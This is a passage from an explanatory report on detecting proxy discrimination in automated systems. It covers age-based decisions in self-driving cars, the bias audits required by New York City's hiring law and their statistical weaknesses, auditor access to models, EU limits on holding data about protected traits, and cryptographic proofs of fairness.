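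The paper explains why outcomes alone can hide such a calculation. In its example, a bank infers race from postcodes but also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing, so that its offers no longer correlate with race. The car's opposite preferences by day and at night hide its use of age in the same way. Paired scenes would reveal that use at either time of day, because changing a person's apparent age changes whom the car hits. They would miss a preference that appears only in untested conditions, such as snow, but looking inside the program could reveal it. The paper's methods work on decision trees, random forests and logistic regression, all much simpler than a driving network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* offers a partial substitute, because it records which internal features change most after an edit.

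*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* leaves people to judge whether using a detected proxy is wrong, partly because the law allows some proxies on grounds of business necessity.

### A child with an adult's height

An examiner will have difficulty changing only a pedestrian's age when the paired scenarios compare an adult with a child. Keeping the adult's height of 1.75 metres would make a seven-year-old unrealistically tall, but using a child's height would mean the scenarios differ in both age and height.

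Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is more than a practical difficulty. Causal tests assume *modularity*, meaning that one can change a cause and leave the rest of the causal diagram as it is. They think this assumption fails for sex and race because many supposed effects of these traits are part of what the traits are. They compare sex with being Catholic. Believing in the resurrection and attending Mass are part of being Catholic rather than effects of it, so it makes little sense to ask what effect being Catholic has when both are held fixed.

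Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were accepted. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal analysis treats choice of department as an effect of sex and holds it fixed to find the direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so holding department choice fixed removes some of what the study set out to examine.

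Age differs from sex and race because date of birth does not depend on social meanings. But a car cannot detect date of birth, only the height, proportions, skin, posture and movement that together make someone look like a child. Testing the car with an adult-sized seven-year-old reveals little about how it treats children. Such a test also has the problem that Sonna and Grastien found in tests on people who do not exist.

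Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues review several replies in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. The legal scholar James Greiner and the statistician Donald Rubin propose studying the effect of a *perceived* trait. This suits a car, which relies only on its sensors. However, perceived age is built from perceived height and posture, so the same question arises about perceived age. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger proposes treating features such as names as signals of a trait and changing those signals. Mossé and colleagues object that if every such feature is only a signal, there may be nothing left for the trait to consist of.

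On a third view, a trait is what the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow call a "bundle of sticks". It is a high-level description that covers many lower-level features, as "red" covers crimson and scarlet. Changing something from red to blue always means changing one particular shade to another, but we can still say that a bird pecks at an object because it is red. Likewise, changing a person from young to old means changing some of the features that make up age. Different changes may have different effects, so the examiner has to say which ones matter morally and test those.

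For a car, the examiner can do this without inventing impossible people:

| Swap | What changes | What a changed path would show |
|---|---|---|
| Adult of 1.50 m for adult of 1.80 m | height | the car responds to height |
| Tall thirteen-year-old for adult of the same height | face, proportions, posture | the car responds to signs of age other than height |
| Typical seven-year-old for typical adult | the whole bundle | the car treats children and adults differently |

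If only the first and last swaps change the path, height probably explains the difference. Whether that breaks the rule is a legal question. Tang and colleagues count height as a protected attribute, and the German memorandum's list of characteristics is open-ended, so a court might not need to decide whether height counts as part of age.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that anyone who applies a counterfactual test first has to choose which alternative worlds to consider. An authority should publish its choice before the test, or the manufacturer and its critics will each pick the swap that suits them.

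### Giving the planner less information

A regulator could require that the planner never receive information about a person's appearance, instead of testing how the planner uses it. For each person, the planner would get only the label "person", a position and a velocity. Replacing one person with another at the same position and velocity would not change the planner's inputs, so it could not change the decision. The regulator would not need statistics to check that part of the system.

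The driving agent that receives four numbers about each pedestrian comes close to this design. Such a design also makes controlled experiments easy. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), for example, is a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, so researchers can move a vehicle or add a pedestrian by editing the list.

The restriction does not cover the software that produces the list. A detector may miss a child or place her 30 cm from where she is, and the planner will act on the error. Velocity also remains a proxy for age, so the faster-walker policy is still possible. An authority would have to test the whole car and inspect the connection between its parts.

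A planner must be able to tell children from adults to take special care around children. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries. According to The Washington Times (2026), the company said that the car had braked from 17 to 6 mph and that, by its own model, a human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution given, among other things, the nearby school at drop-off time and "the presence of young pedestrians".

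A car can use a map and a clock to slow down near a school without recognising anyone's age. But to slow down for a child chasing a ball down an ordinary street, it has to detect that she is a child, or at least that she moves like one.

### The York workshop

In November 2019, the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles commissioned a workshop at the University of York on whether vehicles should detect and act on the characteristics protected by the Equality Act. Twenty people from universities, industry and government attended. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Automated Vehicles & Discrimination* (2020) reports that the participants thought the necessary sensing was not yet feasible. They preferred predicting accurately where people will move, and using other general safety mechanisms, to identifying protected characteristics. They also worried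 that a car would have to rely on imperfect proxies, such as using the presence of a wheelchair to infer disability.

The participants separated "input ethics", meaning how developers program and train a vehicle, from "outcome ethics", meaning how the vehicle should behave. They doubted that government could usefully dictate the inputs and wanted it to set outcomes, with tests across diverse scenarios. The report recommends that government look into providing test data that represents people with protected characteristics, and that industry verify that a vehicle recognises all kinds of people. Examiners could therefore record the protected traits of people in the tests even if the car did not use those traits when driving.

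The technical objection has weakened since 2019. Yoldas and colleagues used ready-made models to estimate pedestrians' age and gender from street photographs, although they did not check whether the estimates were correct. The preference for predicting movement also does not rule out inferring age. Children move less predictably than adults, so learning to identify children could make a model's predictions more accurate. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme allowed that views might change once vehicles were on the road and more data was available.

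### Allowing age for caution only

A compromise would let the car use age to drive carefully but not to choose whom to endanger. Ordinary planning would slow the car when a child is near. Once every available path endangered someone's life, a separate module that receives only positions and velocities would take over. Mbrice and colleagues have built a separate module for imminent collisions, though not to hide traits. The compromise would also fit the German and EU bans, which apply only to unavoidable danger to life.

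Age could still influence the final choice through what the car did earlier. Suppose the car passes between a child and an adult, leaving 1.5 metres on the child's side and 1 metre on the adult's. If both then step out, the car is closer to the adult and needs a smaller swerve to miss the child. The final module will therefore tend to hit the adult, even though it receives no information about age.

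A regulator could reduce this effect by letting the car slow down for a child but not move over for one. Slowing down makes a collision less dangerous for everyone in front of the car, whereas moving over shifts risk from the child to the adult. The York participants similarly said that automated vehicles should raise safety for everyone and not target specific people for better outcomes. The ban on moving over should apply only when someone is on the other side, because moving away from a child on an otherwise empty street endangers nobody.

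The regulator would also have to define when the final module takes over. If it takes over too late, the car can use age until just before the impact, but if it takes over too early, the car stops treating children as children while it could still avoid them. An end-to-end network has no obvious point for the switch, so its developers would have to add a module or edit the network's internal state in the last moments.

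Paired scenes can test both stages. If each pair starts at the moment of takeover, with the car in the same place and at the same speed, the test shows whether the final choice depends on age. If each pair starts ten seconds earlier, the test shows how much the car's caution has already shifted the danger. Even a car that passes both tests would sometimes hit a frail person when hitting a sturdier one would have been less likely to kill, because the final module cannot tell them apart.

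## Outside audits and New York City's hiring law

An authority that approves cars can build any scene it wants to test, but auditors of hiring software usually work from records of what the software did to real applicants, because New York City requires that evidence. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was one of the first US laws on AI in employment, and the city has enforced it since July 2023.

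### What the law requires

Employers may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in New York City unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

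The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they use the tool in any of these ways.

The auditor must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The required comparisons don't include age or disability, so a tool could reject every applicant over fifty and the audit could still show no disparity. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) cite research that attributes the short list of traits partly to industry lobbying.

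The hiring law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad audit result. The city's guidance notes that other discrimination laws still apply, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* cites a recent disparate-impact amendment to the state's human rights law. A rejected applicant could therefore use a published audit as evidence of indirect discrimination.

### The impact ratio

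For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The city's law sets no threshold for this ratio, but under the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

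Some tools score applicants without selecting them. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and four women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

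Even an accurate ratio doesn't show what caused a gap. One tool might select fewer women because it measures typing speed for a typing job, and another because it marks down graduates of women's colleges. If both advance 50 men and 40 women, their audits are identical, although only the second tool uses a proxy for sex. A ratio of 1.00 doesn't rule out a proxy either, because another factor can offset its effect, as with the bank that inferred race from postcodes.

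### Small groups and missing answers

The city's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants in 14 combinations of race and sex. White men have the highest selection rate, 52.2%. The last column below gives the 95% confidence interval for each ratio, calculated as if the white men's rate were exact.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 385 | 197 | 0.98 | 0.89 to 1.08 |
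| Hispanic or Latino women | 190 | 82 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.96 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 0.79 | 0.41 to 1.23 |

Only one of the 14 ratios is below 0.8, the one for the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more of them would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor is allowed to omit this ratio because the group makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. An auditor would need about 58,000 applicants to estimate the selection rate of a group this rare to within 5 percentage points.

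Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate makes the problem worse, because when many groups are small, the highest rate is partly due to chance. In the city's second example, 168 applicants fall into 14 groups, two of which have only four members each. If that tool ignored race and sex, a group of four would have at most one member above the median score 31% of the time. Some larger group would nearly always have at least half its members above the median, so a group of four with at most one would have a ratio of 0.5 or less. At least one of the two groups would get a ratio that low about 53% of the time.

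Employers can enlarge the sample by pooling their records with those of other employers that use the same tool, but pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.40. The other employers together select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.94, and the first employer may publish that figure as its own audit result.

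Applicants who don't state their race or sex cause further uncertainty. Unlike Colorado's draft insurance rule, the city's rules do not let auditors estimate the missing traits, so gaps remain, and Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. They calculated how much the gaps could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were successful, and *x* people's traits are unknown, its true selection rate lies between

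s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

In the city's first example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could fall below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure was 28% under the more realistic assumption that people of unknown race or sex had the same mix of traits as the other applicants.

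### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These low numbers don't establish widespread lawbreaking, because nobody outside a company can tell whether it broke the law or decided that its software was out of scope. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

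Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible. If an audit contains 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits will contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will be due to chance, particularly in small groups. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

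Some audits showed very little about how the hiring tools work in practice. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the applicants' scores were random numbers, so the results had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability among the problems they had while building software for these audits.

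### Enforcement up to late 2026

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. State auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, but the state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

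The city agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their post appeared on the blog of DCI, a firm that conducts these bias audits. The agency declined to study why so few people complain or to create a process for finding violations without a complaint. That is a serious gap, because applicants have no reason to complain about a tool the employer never told them about.

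Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November law firm alert, reports that the agency has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The law's audit requirement has not changed. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees.

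Federal changes could weaken the audits indirectly. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger private employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the federal employment agency voted to propose abolishing the form (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). If the form is abolished, the city might have to define the categories itself. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has also submitted for White House review a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on hiring procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The city's formula would survive because the city defines it separately, but readers of the audits would lose the four-fifths rule as their usual benchmark.

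Other states have chosen different methods. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as proxies for protected traits, according to *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An inspector can easily check whether zip codes are among a model's inputs, but other inputs can also act as proxies. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices to applicants instead of audits, and its courts may consider an employer's bias testing as evidence.

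### What more access would add

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate impact ratios from a spreadsheet without running the tool.

A *black-box audit* goes further, because the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. If two applications differ only in the name of a college and the tool accepts one and rejects the other, the auditor has shown that the college name affected a decision. Finding no such pair proves much less, because a tool that reads 40 yes-or-no facts can receive over a trillion different applications, and the auditor will try only a tiny fraction of them. A provider that knows the test in advance may also appear to comply when it does not.

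Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue for two further kinds of access. *White-box* access lets auditors inspect and alter the model's weights and internal states. *Outside-the-box* access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

| Evidence available | Question the auditor can answer |
|---|---|
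| Records of past decisions | Do results differ between groups? |
| Black-box access | Does changing a trait or proxy change the decisions tested? |
| White-box access | Does the model use information about the trait that it encodes? |
| Outside-the-box access | What did the developers train the model to predict, and from which records? |

White-box access would let an auditor repeat Karvonen and Marks's experiment, which shrank the hiring gap by editing language models' internal representations of race and sex. As with the X-ray models, such an edit may miss some of the information about those traits. For some problems, documentation is more useful than the weights. In the American care programme, one line saying that the model predicted cost would have shown an auditor where the racial bias came from.

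Companies object that such access exposes trade secrets and makes it easier to steal a model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work through restricted interfaces or on the company's premises, under legal agreements. These arrangements protect the company's secrets, but the public then has to trust the auditor's account of what the model does.

### Legal limits on holding trait data

Auditors can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to each group. The joint measure of proxies by Ceccon and colleagues also requires these records.

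Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Disability will usually count as health data. Age and sex are not on the list, so a carmaker that tests for age bias faces only the ordinary data protection rules, while an employer that tests for racial bias needs an exception. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a listed trait indirectly, such as a partner's name, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The prohibition therefore probably also applies to an auditor who estimates race from names.

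Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes a narrow exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools. They may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

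Read literally, the ban on sharing stops a provider from giving an independent auditor the records it collected under the exception. The provider could run the auditor's program itself and return only group totals, but the auditor would have to trust that the provider ran it on the right records. The exception also does not help carmakers, because the AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle-approval rules.

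In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader exception in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. It would cover companies that use AI systems as well as those that provide them, and systems outside the high-risk category, if the processing was necessary and proportionate. An employer could then check how a hiring tool it bought affects its own applicants. The exception still would not specify what the employer should check. Ceccon and colleagues observe that current rules require efforts to detect bias but do not define what counts as enough.

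Privacy advocates reasonably object to any such exception, because a file of employees' religions or illnesses can lead to discrimination if it leaks or if managers consult it. The case for the exception is that without the file, nobody can show that a model has inferred these traits when it wasn't given them.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

Some researchers want to avoid the conflict between secrecy and inspection by using *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The company first publishes a commitment, a digital seal on its model's weights. It can later prove statements about that model while keeping the weights secret, and it can't swap in another model because the new one wouldn't match the commitment.

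Yadav, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *FairProof*, which issues a certificate for an individual decision. For a customer with features x*, it proves a distance ε such that

f(x) = f(x*) for every x within distance ε of x*,

where f is the model's decision and changes to the protected trait do not count towards the distance. The customer learns that a different sex, even combined with small changes in other features, would have led to the same result. The method works for small, fully connected neural networks, and generating one certificate took about a minute for one of the networks tested.

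The certificate is of limited use against proxies. If a model never receives sex as an input, switching sex does not change its output, and the proof covers only small changes in the other features. Replacing a women's college with a mixed one may be too large a change to fall within ε.

*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) instead proves that a model treats groups similarly across the queries it has answered. The company proves that it computed a sample of those answers with the sealed model, and the sample need not grow with the number of customers. This makes the method practical for networks with tens of millions of parameters, and it ran over 1,300 times as fast as earlier work on neural networks. *FairZK* (2025) proves a limit on unfairness from the model's weights and summary statistics about its inputs, without checking individual answers. This took 343 seconds for a model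 with 47 million parameters, but large language models have thousands of times as many.

Such proofs could fix a weakness of New York's audits, since readers would know that the published figures came from the tool the employer uses. But a proof of equal selection rates, like the impact ratio, covers the result but not the reason for it. The cryptography cannot check whether the records of race and sex are accurate, or whether the people in the data resemble those the model will be used on next year. It also would not supply the missing race or sex data for the 250 applicants in the city's example.
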